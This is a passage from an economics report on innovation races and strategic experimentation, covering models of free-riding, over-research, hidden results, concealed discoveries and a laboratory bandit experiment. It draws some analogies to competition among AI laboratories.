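| 0.1 | rises from 0.124 to 0.138 | rises from 0.023 to 0.070 |
| 0.3 | falls from 0.184 to 0.179 | rises from 0.048 to 0.102 |

Suppose doubling its effort costs a firm 0.05 a year. Neither firm in the table would have paid this before its rival's success, but both would afterwards. The rival's success harms the firm that began at 0.3, yet doubles its reason to work harder. In this example, the follower's reason to work harder increases for almost any starting belief up to about 91%. So if a company spends more after a rival's advance, we can't conclude that the advance was good for it.

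### Long silences and many rivals

Most of the time, firms in a race see no one succeed. In Malueg and Tsutsui's model of a single-stage race, firms cut their effort the longer they go without seeing a success, and may eventually leave. They leave because each must pay a fixed cost for as long as it stays in the race. Hussain points out that without this cost, the firms would never quit altogether.

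Malueg and Tsutsui relied mainly on numerical simulations. Hussain's version has explicit formulas, which make it easier to see how additional rivals affect effort. Each firm's effort equals its belief that the project is feasible multiplied by the effort it would choose if it were certain. With more rivals, a firm that is certain works harder, because it is more likely to lose the prize by being slow. But more rivals also produce more failed attempts, so firms' belief that the project is feasible falls faster.

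In Hussain's equations without discounting, a firm that is certain the project is feasible exerts effort proportional to 2(*N* − 1)/(2*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of firms. This is 2/3 for two firms and 6/7 for four. The table tracks each firm's effort when all of them start with a 50% belief that the project is feasible. An effort of 100% is what a firm would choose if it were certain and had very many rivals, and is assumed to give a hazard rate of 0.5 a year on a feasible project.

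| Years without success | Effort of each firm, two firms | Effort of each firm, four firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 43% |
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 3 | 21% | 15% |

Each of the four firms works harder at first than a firm with only one rival, but less hard after about a year. Even after three years, the four together still do more research than the two. Malueg and Tsutsui had found the same reversal in effort per firm. Hussain considers the extreme case, in which any number of firms can enter for free. So many try at once that if none succeeds immediately, everyone concludes that the project is infeasible and the race ends.

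### Too much research and too little

Moscarini and Squintani, who study races with private information, observe that most economists who had worked on races concluded that firms do too much research, at least if an innovator gains the full social value of its invention. Each firm counts the prize it might win but ignores that winning would take the prize from someone else. Research on bandit games had found that players experiment too little, because they rely on each other's experiments. Dosis and Muthoo modeled a race in which both problems occur.

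Two firms must pass a research stage and then a development stage, and the first to pass both wins a patent. The project may be infeasible, in which case nobody ever succeeds, so the first success at the research stage proves to both firms that it is feasible. The firms see each other's actions and results, do not discount the future, and can stop and restart at any time. In Choi's model, firms could not return after leaving, although he recognised that they might want to. He wrote that a race of this kind could become a waiting game in which every firm prefers the others to enter first.

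Suppose that in Dosis and Muthoo's model a trial costs 1 and has a 20% chance of success if the project is feasible. Once one firm has passed the research stage, the other must decide whether catching up is worth the cost. By their formula, it stays in the race only if the prize is worth more than about 18.06.

If the prize is worth 18, the follower quits and the leader finishes the project alone. The leader needs five more trials on average, so its position is worth 18 − 5 = 13. If the prize is worth 19 instead, the follower stays and competes, which lowers the value of the leader's position to 10.8.

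This affects how long the firms are willing to search at the research stage. A trial there is worth its cost if

belief × 0.2 × value of the leader's position ≥ 1.

The cut-off belief is therefore 38% with a prize of 18 and 46% with a prize of 19. At a belief of 42%, firms would do research for the smaller prize but not for the larger one. Dosis and Muthoo conclude that a fall in the value of a product can increase research on it. This happens only near the point where the follower starts to stay in the race. Elsewhere, a larger prize lowers the cut-off, as expected.

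Dosis and Muthoo compare the outcome with what would be best for both firms together, counting only the prize and the cost of research. Because neither firm minds waiting, only one should work at a time, since a second success at the same moment would be wasted. With a prize of 18, the firms give up at the right level of belief, but often both work when one would be enough. With a prize of 19, they should search until their belief that the project is feasible falls to 36%, but they stop too early, at 46%, and so are more likely to abandon a feasible project. If one firm does pass the research stage, however, both continue at full effort, which is too much.

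Whether a leader wants to publicize its success also depends on the size of the prize. With a prize of 18, it wants to announce its success at once because its rival will then give up, but with a prize of 19, it would rather hide it. Choi, too, suggested that his model might help explain why firms sometimes shelve innovations, and in both models a firm must consider what its rivals would learn from its success.

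### Two firms on the same method

Firms in a race also choose which research method to use. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) gives the example of Alzheimer's research, where a company can build on a drug known to have some effect or try an approach that may not work at all. In the model, two firms are always doing research, and each chooses between an established method with a known hazard rate and an innovative one that is either faster or useless. The firm with the first breakthrough gets a share *α* of the prize, between one half and one, and the other firm gets the rest. Das and Klein interpret *α* as the strength of patent protection.

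If the firms are equally good at using the innovative method, competition does no damage. For any *α*, they choose the same methods as a cartel that maximises their joint profit, and their choices also bring the breakthrough as early as possible on average. This differs from the results on free-riding because a firm that avoids the risky method here gets no separate income for doing so and is still looking for the same breakthrough by other means.

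The result changes when one firm is better at using the innovative method. Suppose the established method has a hazard rate of 0.2 for both firms. If the innovative method works, its hazard rate is 0.5 for the stronger firm and 0.4 for the weaker one. The discount rate is 10%. The stronger firm stays with the innovative method until its belief that the method works falls to 0.2/0.5 = 40%, whatever the patent rules are. If the weaker firm considered only its own chance of a breakthrough, it would switch to the established method at 0.2/0.4 = 50%. From Das and Klein's equations, we can calculate when it actually switches:

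| Winner's share of the prize | Belief at which the weaker firm switches |
|---|---|
| 50% | 65% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 100% | 46% |

Every failed attempt by the weaker firm makes both firms more pessimistic, so the stronger firm abandons the innovative method sooner. If the firms share the prize equally, the weaker firm wants to avoid this, because it would gain just as much from the stronger firm's breakthrough as from its own. It switches to the established method early and leaves the innovative one to the stronger firm, as a cartel would require. If the winner takes everything, the weaker firm benefits when its rival gives up sooner, so it continues with the innovative method even when the established one would give it a better chance of an immediate breakthrough.

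Compared with a cartel, the weaker firm spends too long on the innovative method whenever the winner gets more than half. But the cartel is not the right standard for patients waiting for a drug, who want the breakthrough as soon as possible. On average it comes soonest if the weaker firm switches at 50%, which happens when the winner's share is

*α* = (*r* + *λ*₀) / (*r* + 2*λ*₀),

where *λ*₀ is the hazard rate of the established method. In this example the best share is 60%. A larger share delays the breakthrough because the weaker firm stays with the innovative method for too long, and a smaller one delays it because that firm leaves too early. (The calculation ignores any harm that a hurried project might do.)

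Das and Klein suggest that this could help explain a puzzle in the drug industry. Between 1990 and 2010, research became less productive and more concentrated in risky areas, while an international agreement was strengthening patent protection in many countries. The timing fits their model, but they do not test their explanation against the many other possible reasons for the fall in productivity.

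### What the losers keep

Whether players free-ride or race too hard depends on what those who don't make the breakthrough receive. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2024) changes only one part of the model of conclusive breakthroughs to study this. The total reward from a breakthrough is fixed, but the winner and the losers may receive different shares.

We use the earlier two-player example, in which the safe return is 1 a year, the hazard rate on a feasible project is 0.5 and the discount rate is 0.1. The player who makes the first breakthrough receives 6 at once, and from then on the two players together earn 6 a year. In the original model each gets 3 a year, but now the loser may get less and the winner more by the same amount.

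At a belief of 5%, a player who experiments alone gives up 0.85 a year. If both players would earn 3 after a breakthrough, as in the original model, the prospect of one is worth only 0.5 a year to the player who is experimenting. That player therefore stops too early.

If the loser would earn 1 a year, as it does already, the breakthrough does not affect it. The winner would earn 5, and the prospect of a breakthrough is worth 1.0 a year to the player who experiments. That prospect is worth the same to the group, so the player keeps experimenting for exactly as long as the group would want.

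If the loser would get nothing, a player may continue for too long. At a belief of 4%, experimenting costs 0.88 a year. The prospect of winning is worth 1.0 to the player who experiments, but it costs the other player 0.2, because that player would lose its current income. The group's gain of 0.8 is less than the cost of experimenting, so the research should stop, but it continues because the experimenting player's own gain exceeds that cost. The table shows where research ends for different divisions of the income, starting from a belief of 50%.

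| Loser's yearly income after the breakthrough | Winner's yearly income | Belief at which research ends | Player-years without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7.7% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.6% | 5.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.3% | 6.2 |
| 0 | 6 | between 3.0% and 3.6% | between 6.6 and 6.9 |

The right amount of research is 6.2 player-years in every row, because the total reward never changes. In the first two rows, the players also slow down when approaching the final belief, as they did in the symmetric equilibrium of the original model. For the last row, Wu's results give only a range.

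Wu proves that, in general, players do the right amount of research at the right speed if and only if a breakthrough leaves the losers exactly as well off as before. If losers gain from a breakthrough, players free-ride, and if losers are harmed, they do too much research. A larger reward for the winner doesn't change this condition. It makes each player want to do more research, but it also increases the amount that would be best for the group. Adding players doesn't change the condition either, though it makes any existing inefficiency worse. Since the losers' income has to match the safe return exactly, we should expect most real races to have either free-riding or too much research.

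The table applies to AI developers only by analogy. A company that expects to reproduce a rival's method within months and keep its customers is close to the situation in the first row, and has a reason to let the rival go first. A company that expects a successful rival to take over its existing business is closer to the last row. Because it fears a rival's success, it may continue a project that it thinks will probably fail. The same company could be in different rows for different projects, and nobody has measured the losers' share for any of them.

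Payments between the players can correct the incentives. If the loser would otherwise get nothing, the winner in the example should pay it 10, the present value of the loser's forgone income of 1 a year. Wu imagines a drug regulator enforcing such payments, called "participation trophies". If the loser would earn 3 a year, it should pay the winner 20. For this case, Wu describes people fishing in a lake that may have no fish. Each puts money into a pot for whoever makes the first catch, so nobody wants to sit and watch the others. The regulator only needs to know who won, and the same payments work if the players can't see each other's effort. If nobody can tell who made the breakthrough, dividing part of the reward according to how hard each player was working when it happened is enough.

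These payments work for players with different amounts of resources if each player's guaranteed income is adjusted to match what it could earn without the project. They fail if some players are better than others at turning effort into results, as in Das and Klein's race. The best plan for the group would then have the players stop at different beliefs, so a bonus that gives the most productive player the right incentive would be wrong for the others.

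## What can be inferred when a rival's results are hidden?

Most firms that do research don't see their rivals' results. A firm may know that a rival is working on a project but not what the work has produced. It may hear only of the successes the rival chooses to announce, or see only whether the rival is still in the race. It then has to draw conclusions from what the rival does, and the rival may act with this in mind.

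Even silence is hard to interpret if the rival might be hiding a success. Suppose a firm gives a project a 50% chance of being feasible and knows that a rival has worked on it for a year. If the project is feasible, the rival had a 60% chance of succeeding by now. The firm has heard nothing. How far its belief should fall depends on how many of its successes the rival keeps secret:

| Share of successes kept secret | Chance of silence if feasible | Chance of silence if infeasible | Belief after a silent year |
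|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 100% | 29% |
| Half | 70% | 100% | 41% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the second row, a silent rival may have failed, or it may have succeeded and said nothing. The same figures apply if the firm thinks the rival is equally likely to announce everything or nothing.

### When persistence may signal success

In *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026) study two players who take turns choosing between the safe arm and the risky arm. Each sees the other's choices but not the other's results. As in the model of Keller and colleagues, a success proves that the project is feasible, and one player's success doesn't reduce what the other can gain. A player who has succeeded keeps using the risky arm for ever. A player who sees the other continue with the risky arm therefore has to judge whether the other has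 succeeded or is still trying.

How much can be inferred depends on what the rival would do after a failure. Suppose a rival makes one attempt, which has a 50% chance of success if the project is feasible, and then makes another. If it would have stopped after a failure, the second attempt shows that the first one succeeded. If it would have tried again after a failure with probability 20%, the likelihood ratio for feasibility is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)/0.2 = 3. If it would have tried again regardless, the ratio is 1 and the second attempt provides no evidence of feasibility.

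A small example shows how this changes the amount of research. An attempt costs 1, succeeds half the time if the project is feasible, and pays 4 if it succeeds. Each player makes one choice per period, and money is worth half as much one period later. A lone player's cut-off belief is 40%. Both players start with a belief of 46%, and one failure would lower that belief to 30%. If results were public, player 1 would make one attempt, and if it failed, neither player would try again.

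If results are private, player 2 knows that player 1 made an attempt but not whether it succeeded, so player 2's belief that the project is feasible is still 46%. An attempt now would lose 0.08 on average in immediate returns. Player 1's next choice will reveal the first result even if player 2 waits, so player 2's own attempt is useful only if player 1 failed. The chance that the project is feasible, player 1 failed and player 2 succeeds is 0.46 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 11.5%. Success in that case would bring player 2 future income worth 1, so the expected gain of 0.115 exceeds the immediate loss of 0.08.

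The players thus make two attempts instead of one. If player 1 then continues, player 2 knows that the project is feasible. If both have failed, player 1 stops, which lowers player 2's belief that the project is feasible to 18%, so player 2 stops too. Player 1 could pretend to have succeeded by making another attempt after a failure. But it would lose an average of 0.40 in immediate returns, and the chance that either player succeeds would be worth only about 0.21 to it.

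Whether the extra attempt is desirable depends on the players' initial belief. If they cooperated and shared their results, they would stop once their belief fell to about 31%. Starting from 46%, they would stop after one failure, so the second attempt is one too many. Starting from 50%, one failure would leave them at 33%, so they should try once more. In that case, self-interested players would still stop after one failure if results were public, but would make the right number of attempts if results were private.

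Renault and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of their game, players make at least as many attempts on an infeasible project as they would if results were public. A player who can't see the other's failures is never more pessimistic than one who can. The players also can't encourage each other indefinitely. As each player becomes surer that the other will continue whatever happens, it learns less from the other's persistence, while its own failures accumulate. Both eventually stop if the project is infeasible.

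To find out how far research can go, the three economists define an encouragement cut-off. This is the belief at which a player would just be willing to make one attempt if that led the other player to make one too. In the example, an attempt at belief *p* loses 1 − 2*p* at once. The player's own success is worth 0.5*p*. If it fails, the other player's success is worth a further 0.125*p*, because the good news arrives a period later. Setting 1 − 2*p* equal to 0.625*p* gives a cut-off of 38%, compared with 40% for a lone player. (The encouragement effect described earlier also relies on inducing others to experiment, but there everyone sees the results.)

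The main bounds apply to equilibria in which players never choose at random and draw reasonable conclusions from each other's choices. In particular, a player who sees the other switch to the safe arm must conclude that all the other's attempts so far have failed. Write *N* for the number of attempts that cooperating players would make before giving up. If the starting belief is above the lone player's cut-off, the number of attempts that the two players make on an infeasible project lies between

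*N* − 2 and 2*N*.

The lower bound holds because players in such an equilibrium stop only when at most two more failures would bring them below the cooperative cut-off. The upper bound holds because no player continues after *N* failures of its own. If neither learns from the other while both continue, each may make *N* attempts. The example that starts at 46% reaches this limit, with two attempts where one would be best. With more players, the limit is *N* times the number of players.

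In the December 2025 version of the paper, Renault and colleagues claimed that such equilibria always involve at least the socially optimal amount of experimentation. The May 2026 version allows for a shortfall of up to two attempts, which matters little if *N* is large but a great deal if *N* is 3. Such equilibria may also not exist, especially if players are very patient. In the bandit from the beginning of this report, where a feasible project succeeds 20% of the time, no such equilibrium exists for starting beliefs between about 23% and 29%. Players must then randomise, and the bounds don't cover that case. The paper describes one equilibrium with randomising in which players make one, two or three attempts when two would be best.

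The results also require that players can't communicate. If they could switch between the arms arbitrarily fast, they could use the switches as a code, so the model lets them choose only at fixed times. According to Renault and colleagues, Heidhues, Rady and Strack had already studied a similar game in which players can send each other messages. In that game, a player who knows the project is feasible has no reason to lie about it, and the players can reach the social optimum if they start out optimistic enough.

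### When one firm quits and the other follows

In *Competitive experimentation with private information*, Moscarini and Squintani (2010) study a race in which a firm sees even less. Each firm gets private evidence about the project before the race begins, and then sees only whether its rival has won or quit. The winner takes the whole prize, and a firm that quits can't return. The firms have good reason to keep their evidence secret. A 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing found that firms typically protected their profits through secrecy and a head start.

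A firm in this race can treat its rival's decision to stay as some evidence that the project is feasible. Suppose firms A and B each ran a pilot study with a good, fair or poor result. The probabilities of these results are 50%, 30% and 20% if the project is feasible, and 20%, 30% and 50% if it is infeasible. The better B's result was, the longer B will stay. A will quit if its belief that the project is feasible falls below 30%.

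After some time without a success, A would put the chance that the project is feasible at 26% if it knew nothing about B's pilot. But B is still in the race, and a firm with a poor pilot would have left by now, so A can infer that B's pilot was fair or good. The chance of such a pilot is 80% if the project is feasible and 50% if it is not. This likelihood ratio of 1.6 raises A's belief to 36%, so A stays.

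Then B quits, and A infers that B's pilot was only fair. A fair pilot is equally likely on either kind of project, so A's belief drops to 26%, and A quits immediately. A also realises that it should have quit earlier, when its belief would first have fallen below 30% if B's presence had not misled it. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse and prove that it occurs whenever the rival quits shortly before the firm itself had planned to. The firms have been herding, since each stayed partly because the other did.

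If the rival quits much earlier, the remaining firm may still be confident enough to continue alone. The firm that quit then regrets giving up too soon, which Moscarini and Squintani call the quitter's curse. Firms can also imitate each other when deciding whether to enter, as a firm with middling evidence will take part only if it sees its rival do so.

If the firms' initial evidence were public, they would almost always quit at different times unless they were equally efficient. A firm with higher costs or a smaller prize would need to be more optimistic about the project to continue, so it would leave first. Moscarini and Squintani therefore propose a test. The timing of exits suggests private evidence if firms with very different costs abandon a project almost together, or if firms that look alike leave at very different times.

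Their example of joint exit is the fifth-generation computer, a machine meant to rely on massive parallel processing. Teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and continental Europe all worked on it in the mid-1980s and gave it up in the early 1990s. But the few machines they built failed commercially, and everyone could see it. In the model, public bad news accumulates gradually, so firms leave at different times. A single large piece of public bad news could make them all leave at once, and the test can't distinguish that from herding.

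Private evidence can lengthen or shorten a race. When the survivor's curse occurs, the two firms together spend longer on a fruitless project than they would with public evidence. But an inefficient firm with good private evidence may outlast an efficient one with poor evidence, in which case total research is shorter.

### Why the worse-informed firm may win

Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Startups and Upstarts*, use a similar race to ask why start-ups so often beat established firms. Their two firms have the same costs, chance of success and prize. The only difference is that the established firm has better evidence about whether the innovation is feasible. They show that there is an equilibrium in which the start-up still wins more often and earns more.

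Suppose the innovation has a 50% chance of being feasible. The established firm's evidence is correct 80% of the time and the start-up's 70%. Each firm has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year on a feasible project, and research is worth its cost only while the belief that the project is feasible is above 25%. The table shows what happens in this equilibrium if neither firm succeeds.

| Established firm's evidence | Start-up's evidence | Belief if both were known | Research |
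|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 90% | Both firms, for 3.3 years |
| Good | Bad | 63% | Both firms, for 1.6 years |
| Bad | Good | 37% | Start-up alone, for 1.1 years |
| Bad | Bad | 10% | None |

An established firm with bad evidence has a belief of 20% and leaves at once. If it stayed to find out what the start-up knows, it would have to wait 1.6 years, which is when a start-up with bad evidence would leave. By then, the established firm's belief would be only about 10% even if it learned that the start-up's evidence was good. The start-up learns almost immediately what the established firm knows, by seeing whether it stays.

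When the start-up has good evidence and the established firm does not, the start-up carries on alone. The established firm never carries on alone, because a start-up with bad evidence sees that the established firm is optimistic and stays too. In this example, if the innovation is feasible, the start-up has a 43% chance of winning and the established firm has a 37% chance.

Neither firm could gain by making its own evidence worse, and a firm working alone is more likely to succeed if it is better informed. The established firm loses out because its evidence is too good for it to wait for the start-up's. Awaya and Krishna prove that this is the only equilibrium if the gap in the quality of evidence is large enough.

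Awaya and Krishna suggest that their result may explain why start-up founders look overconfident. A start-up that continues after a better-informed firm has left may simply have favourable evidence of its own. But the theory competes with older explanations. Awaya and Krishna cite a study of disk-drive makers in which Igami estimated that about 60% of the turnover between generations of drives came from established firms' reluctance to replace their own products. Igami did not measure which firms had better information.

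### Repeating a rival's dead ends

In drug research, a company's successes become public when it patents them, but it usually doesn't disclose its failures. Akcigit and Liu (2011), in *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation*, model two firms in this position. Both start on a risky project that is either a valuable drug or a dead end. They can also switch to a safe project, such as improving an existing drug, that is certain to succeed eventually. A firm that discovers the risky project is a dead end switches to the safe one without telling its rival, because a rival that knew would switch too and compete with it there.

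Suppose that the rival makes discoveries at rate *λ*, whichever project it is working on and whether or not the risky project is a dead end. On a good project, the chance that the firm has heard nothing from its rival after time *t* is e^(−*λt*). On a dead end, there are two ways in which the firm might have heard nothing. The rival may have discovered nothing, or it may have found the dead end, moved to the safe project and not finished there yet. The chance of silence is then (1 + *λt*)e^(−*λt*), so the likelihood ratio is

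1 / (1 + *λt*).

In this model, a rival's silence makes a firm more pessimistic only because the rival may have found a dead end and left. If firms announced dead ends, silence would be equally likely on both kinds of project, so it would not make anyone more pessimistic.

Akcigit and Liu illustrate the model with figures based on drug industry reports. The risky project has a one-in-six chance of being good. The stronger firm makes discoveries at a rate of 6.5% a month, and the weaker one at 2.6%. After three years of silence, the weaker firm's odds that the risky project is good have fallen by a factor of 1 + 0.065 × 36 = 3.34, which puts its belief below 6%. It then switches to the safe project, even though neither firm may have learned anything about the risky one. If the stronger firm completes the safe project before then, the weaker firm's belief drops to zero, because the stronger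 firm would have switched only after finding that the risky project was a dead end.

When results are hidden in this setting, firms continue work that their rival already knows to be useless, and the weaker firm gives up on some projects too soon. In simulations, the firms together spent 14.9 years of research and $499 million for each successful risky drug, compared with 11 years and $382 million if they had shared everything. Nearly all of the firms' loss came from repeating dead ends. Giving up too soon added little to that loss but delayed some drugs for years, and the calculation leaves out the effect on patients who would have used them. The figures come from a simple model with rough inputs, so they illustrate the possible size of the problem and don't measure actual waste in the industry.

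Secrecy causes large losses even if the firms have almost nothing to compete for. When the safe project would bring a net return of just $1, hiding dead ends still destroyed 12% of the total value of the research, because a firm that gains a dollar by hiding a dead end has no reason to care that its rival loses millions.

Akcigit and Liu propose letting a firm sell information about its dead ends. A mediator would check the reported dead end and pass on a payment from the other firm. The firms need a mediator because a buyer who has already seen the information has no reason to pay for it. The payment that makes prompt reporting worthwhile is proportional to the net return on the safe project, so in the $1 case it would be less than a dollar. Akcigit and Liu don't claim their scheme is practical, since it depends on details of the model and requires firms to prove their failures.

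### Does publishing results lead to more research?

Hidden results lengthened research in Renault and colleagues' game, but they can also shorten it if firms fear being beaten to publication. *The effects of rivalry on scientific progress under public vs private learning* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren, 2023) studies two scientists who can each publish a modest result now or keep looking for a breakthrough. The first to publish gets the value of their best result, and the other gets nothing.

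Suppose a modest result is worth 1, a breakthrough is worth 8, and there is a 60% chance that a breakthrough is feasible. An experiment produces a result 40% of the time. If a breakthrough is feasible, 30% of results are breakthroughs; otherwise, all are modest. There are two periods, and waiting reduces the value of a result by 10%. After the first period, one of the scientists has a modest result and must decide whether to publish it.

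If the scientists can see each other's results, each one's decision depends on what the other has found. When the rival has nothing, waiting is worth 1.07 and the scientist should continue. When the rival also has a modest result, waiting is worth only 0.75, even if the rival waits too. Two modest results make a breakthrough look less likely, and the rival now has something to publish.

If results are private, the scientist thinks there is a 64% chance that the rival has nothing. Waiting is then worth 0.95 on average, so the scientist publishes immediately. Research stops early even when the rival has nothing and both could have continued.

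In the two-period model, Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues find that public results tend to lead to more research when scientists doubt that a breakthrough is feasible, when breakthroughs are rare even if feasible, and when experiments often produce nothing. Private results can lead to more research when a breakthrough is probably feasible, experiments usually produce something, and breakthroughs are neither very rare nor very common. Under those conditions, seeing a rival's modest result mainly makes both scientists rush to publish.

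More research is not always better. In one of the paper's examples, two scientists whose results are private both continue after modest findings, although they would have known to stop if they had pooled their evidence. With more than two periods, the comparison between public and private results is complicated, and the paper proves that public results are better only for some parameter values. The authors think conditions in science usually resemble those that favour openness, partly because landmark papers are rare, but they don't estimate these conditions for any field.

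In an earlier model by Hopenhayn and Squintani, secrecy prolongs research by reducing the fear of being beaten. The players in that model know how likely each kind of result is, so they have nothing to learn from each other about feasibility. In Akcigit and Liu's model, nobody can win early with a partial result, and sharing information always makes the firms jointly better off. Whether openness lengthens research therefore depends on how much rivals can learn from each other and how much they fear being beaten.

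### Why a firm might conceal a success

A firm that makes an important discovery on the way to a product also has to decide whether to reveal it. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) studies two firms that can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a new one that would make development faster. The paper compares this choice to that of vaccine makers who could use established methods or work on messenger RNA. A firm that finds the new technology can keep it secret, or patent it and sell its rival a licence.

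Suppose that, on average, development takes five years with the old technology and one year with the new one, and finding the new one takes two and a half years. A firm that doesn't know its rival has already found the new technology may keep looking for it, which gives the firm a 14% chance of winning. If the firm knew, it would switch to the old technology because there was too little time left to search, and its chance would be 17%. Kim and Poggi call this switch a fall-back strategy.

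Disclosure therefore helps the rival even if it never buys a licence. It also reduces what the rival will pay for one, because the rival has a better alternative. But a licence gets the product finished sooner, which saves both firms research costs, and the patent holder can charge for this.

The size of the prize determines which effect is larger. Suppose that the discoverer may go on using its technology even if the rival later patents it, and that a rival who sees nothing keeps looking for the new technology. If each firm's research costs *c* a year, the discoverer can expect

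- 0.83 × prize − 0.17*c* if it patents and licenses the technology;
- 0.86 × prize − 0.86*c* if it keeps the technology secret.

With a licence, both firms develop the product equally fast, so the discoverer wins only half the time, and the rest of the 0.83 comes from the licence fee. If the discoverer keeps the secret, it wins 86% of the time, but the race lasts longer and it earns no fee to offset its research costs. It should keep the secret if the prize is worth more than about 29 years of its research costs, and disclose otherwise.

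Kim and Poggi's general result has the same form. Firms conceal their discoveries when the prize is large and the law strongly protects those who were using a technology before someone else patented it. If that protection is weak, firms disclose, because a firm that keeps quiet may lose the right to use its own discovery. With strong protection, raising the prize at first speeds up innovation, because firms start to do research, but raising it further may slow innovation down, because they stop sharing what they find.

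### Which case fits AI laboratories?

AI laboratories publish selected successes and rarely publish failures. This most resembles the situation above from Akcigit and Liu, in which rivals hear of each other's successes but not their dead ends or decisions to work on something else. If a laboratory stops hearing about a method a rival was pursuing, the rival may have found that it doesn't work, and the laboratory may be about to spend months finding out the same thing. This is an analogy, because none of these economists studied AI companies.

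Akcigit and Liu's model fits AI development poorly in one important respect. Firms in the model announce every success because they need a patent to profit from it, but an AI laboratory can use a better training method in its own products without explaining or mentioning it. It may also release a model long after building it. Its silence is therefore weaker evidence of failure than silence in the drug example. Kim and Poggi's work suggests that laboratories will be more tempted to hide results when there is more to win. The discoverer in their model earns licence fees when it discloses. A laboratory that simply publishes a method earns none, so it has even less reason to publish.

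The other models fit less well. Rivals may notice some of a laboratory's effort, such as the researchers it hires or the data centres it builds, but they often can't tell which method the effort is for. That makes it hard for them to infer anything from the laboratory's persistence, which the players in Renault and colleagues' model can do. A laboratory can also abandon a method without leaving the industry, so its rivals may never see the exit that triggers the survivor's curse.

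Selective publication also weakens the evidence from the successes that laboratories announce. In the example at the beginning of this report, a demonstration had a 60% chance of succeeding if a method would work for the observer too and a 10% chance if it would not. Its success raised the observer's belief that the method would work from 20% to 60%. Suppose instead that the rival tried five independent demonstrations and published only the best. The chance that at least one succeeded is 99% if the method would work for the observer and 41% if it would not. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 2.4, and the observer's belief should rise only to 38%. Moonshot's figures for K0-math came from the company's own tests, so to interpret them, a rival would have needed to know how many other tests Moonshot had run.

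## Do people and firms behave as the models predict?

To test these models, a researcher has to know what each player had seen, and how promising the project looked, when making each choice. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the odds and records every choice. Offshore drilling and drug trials come fairly close to these conditions, because public records show who tried what, when, and often with what result.

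### Free-riding in the laboratory

For *Bandits in the lab*, Johannes Hoelzemann and Nicolas Klein turned the model of Keller and colleagues into a computer game, which 100 volunteers in Sydney played in groups of two or three. Each player chose, second by second, between a safe option that paid 10 points a second and a risky one that had a 50% chance of being good. A good risky option paid 2,500 points at random moments, once every 100 seconds on average, and a bad one paid nothing. The games ended at random, after two minutes on average, which gave players a reason to be impatient. Each group played six games, and each player was paid their earnings from one of them.

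In half the groups, the risky option was either good for every member or bad for every member. In the other half, the computer drew each member's option separately, so a partner's results were no help in judging one's own. Players in both halves could see each other's choices and winnings. Comparing the two halves therefore shows how people's behavior changes when their partners' results are informative.

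With these numbers, a lone player should keep using the risky option until the belief that it is good falls to 23%, after about two minutes without a success. For players who share an option, there are two main predictions. In the best equilibrium that Hörner and colleagues found, which relies on the threat of punishment, everyone continues to 23% just as a lone player would. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, the players take turns, and at beliefs between 23% and about 35% at least one of them rests. (Players had to use one option or the other at any moment, so they could not divide their effort as in the symmetric equilibrium.)

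| What players did | Pairs, separate options | Pairs, shared option | Threes, separate options | Threes, shared option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the risky option at beliefs above about 36% | 90% | 68% | 93% | 63% |
| Time on the risky option at beliefs from 23% to about 35% | 78% | 51% | 78% | 51% |
| Games in which a player used a single cut-off | 83% | 29% | 79% | 33% |
| Time before the first success with exactly one player experimenting | 20% | 63% | 8% | 50% |
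| Switches between options per player and game | 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The players did free-ride. At beliefs between 23% and 35%, where in theory they had a reason to free-ride, they used the risky option about half the time if they shared it and 78% of the time if they didn't. They also seem to have taken turns, since one player often experimented alone and the players switched options frequently. When players could learn nothing from their partners' results, most used a simple cut-off.

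The best equilibrium fails this test, because players following it would have behaved almost the same in both conditions. Hoelzemann and Klein find this puzzling, since players could have reached that equilibrium by acting as if they were alone. But the players had little reason to look for it. Hoelzemann and Klein calculate that it would earn each member of a pair an average of 1,699 points per game, compared with 1,688 to 1,691 for taking turns.

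Turn-taking fits the data better, though not in every respect. At beliefs above 36%, a player gains by experimenting whatever the others do, yet players with a shared option experimented only about two thirds of the time. They may have planned to pause later but misjudged how far the belief had fallen. If so, sharing should reduce experimentation most at the beliefs where players gain by free-riding. Hoelzemann and Klein found this in pairs but not in groups of three, so a general habit of leaving work to others would explain the results in the larger groups equally well.

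Below 23%, nobody should use the risky option. In the two games that lasted long enough to check, players with separate options still used it 66% to 76% of the time, and players with a shared option used it 33% to 51% of the time. People experimented less as failures accumulated, but much more gradually than in any equilibrium.

Eye tracking confirmed that players knew when their partners' results mattered. In pairs, players directed 39% of their glances at their partner's results when the two shared an option and 14% when they didn't. They also benefited from what they saw. Groups of three averaged 1,420 points per player with a shared option and 981 with separate ones, for the same random draws. Pairs averaged 1,236 and 1,031, but that difference could more easily be due to chance.

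Single-player experiments may help explain why the models fit behavior only loosely. Hudja and Woods, whose work Hoelzemann and Klein review, found that people playing this game alone explored less than they should. Gans, Knox and Croson found that simple rules, such as switching after a fixed number of failures in a row, predicted choices better than the optimal strategy. Someone who followed such a rule and also counted a partner's failures would respond to those failures roughly as the model predicts, without calculating a belief.

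### Waiting for the neighbour to drill

Oil companies have the same reason to wait, with millions of dollars at stake. From 1954 the US government auctioned drilling rights to tracts of seabed in the Gulf of Mexico, many in areas where nobody had drilled before. If a buyer didn't start exploring within five years, the tract went back to the government. Neighbouring tracts often have similar geology, so a company can learn something about its own prospects from a neighbour's well.

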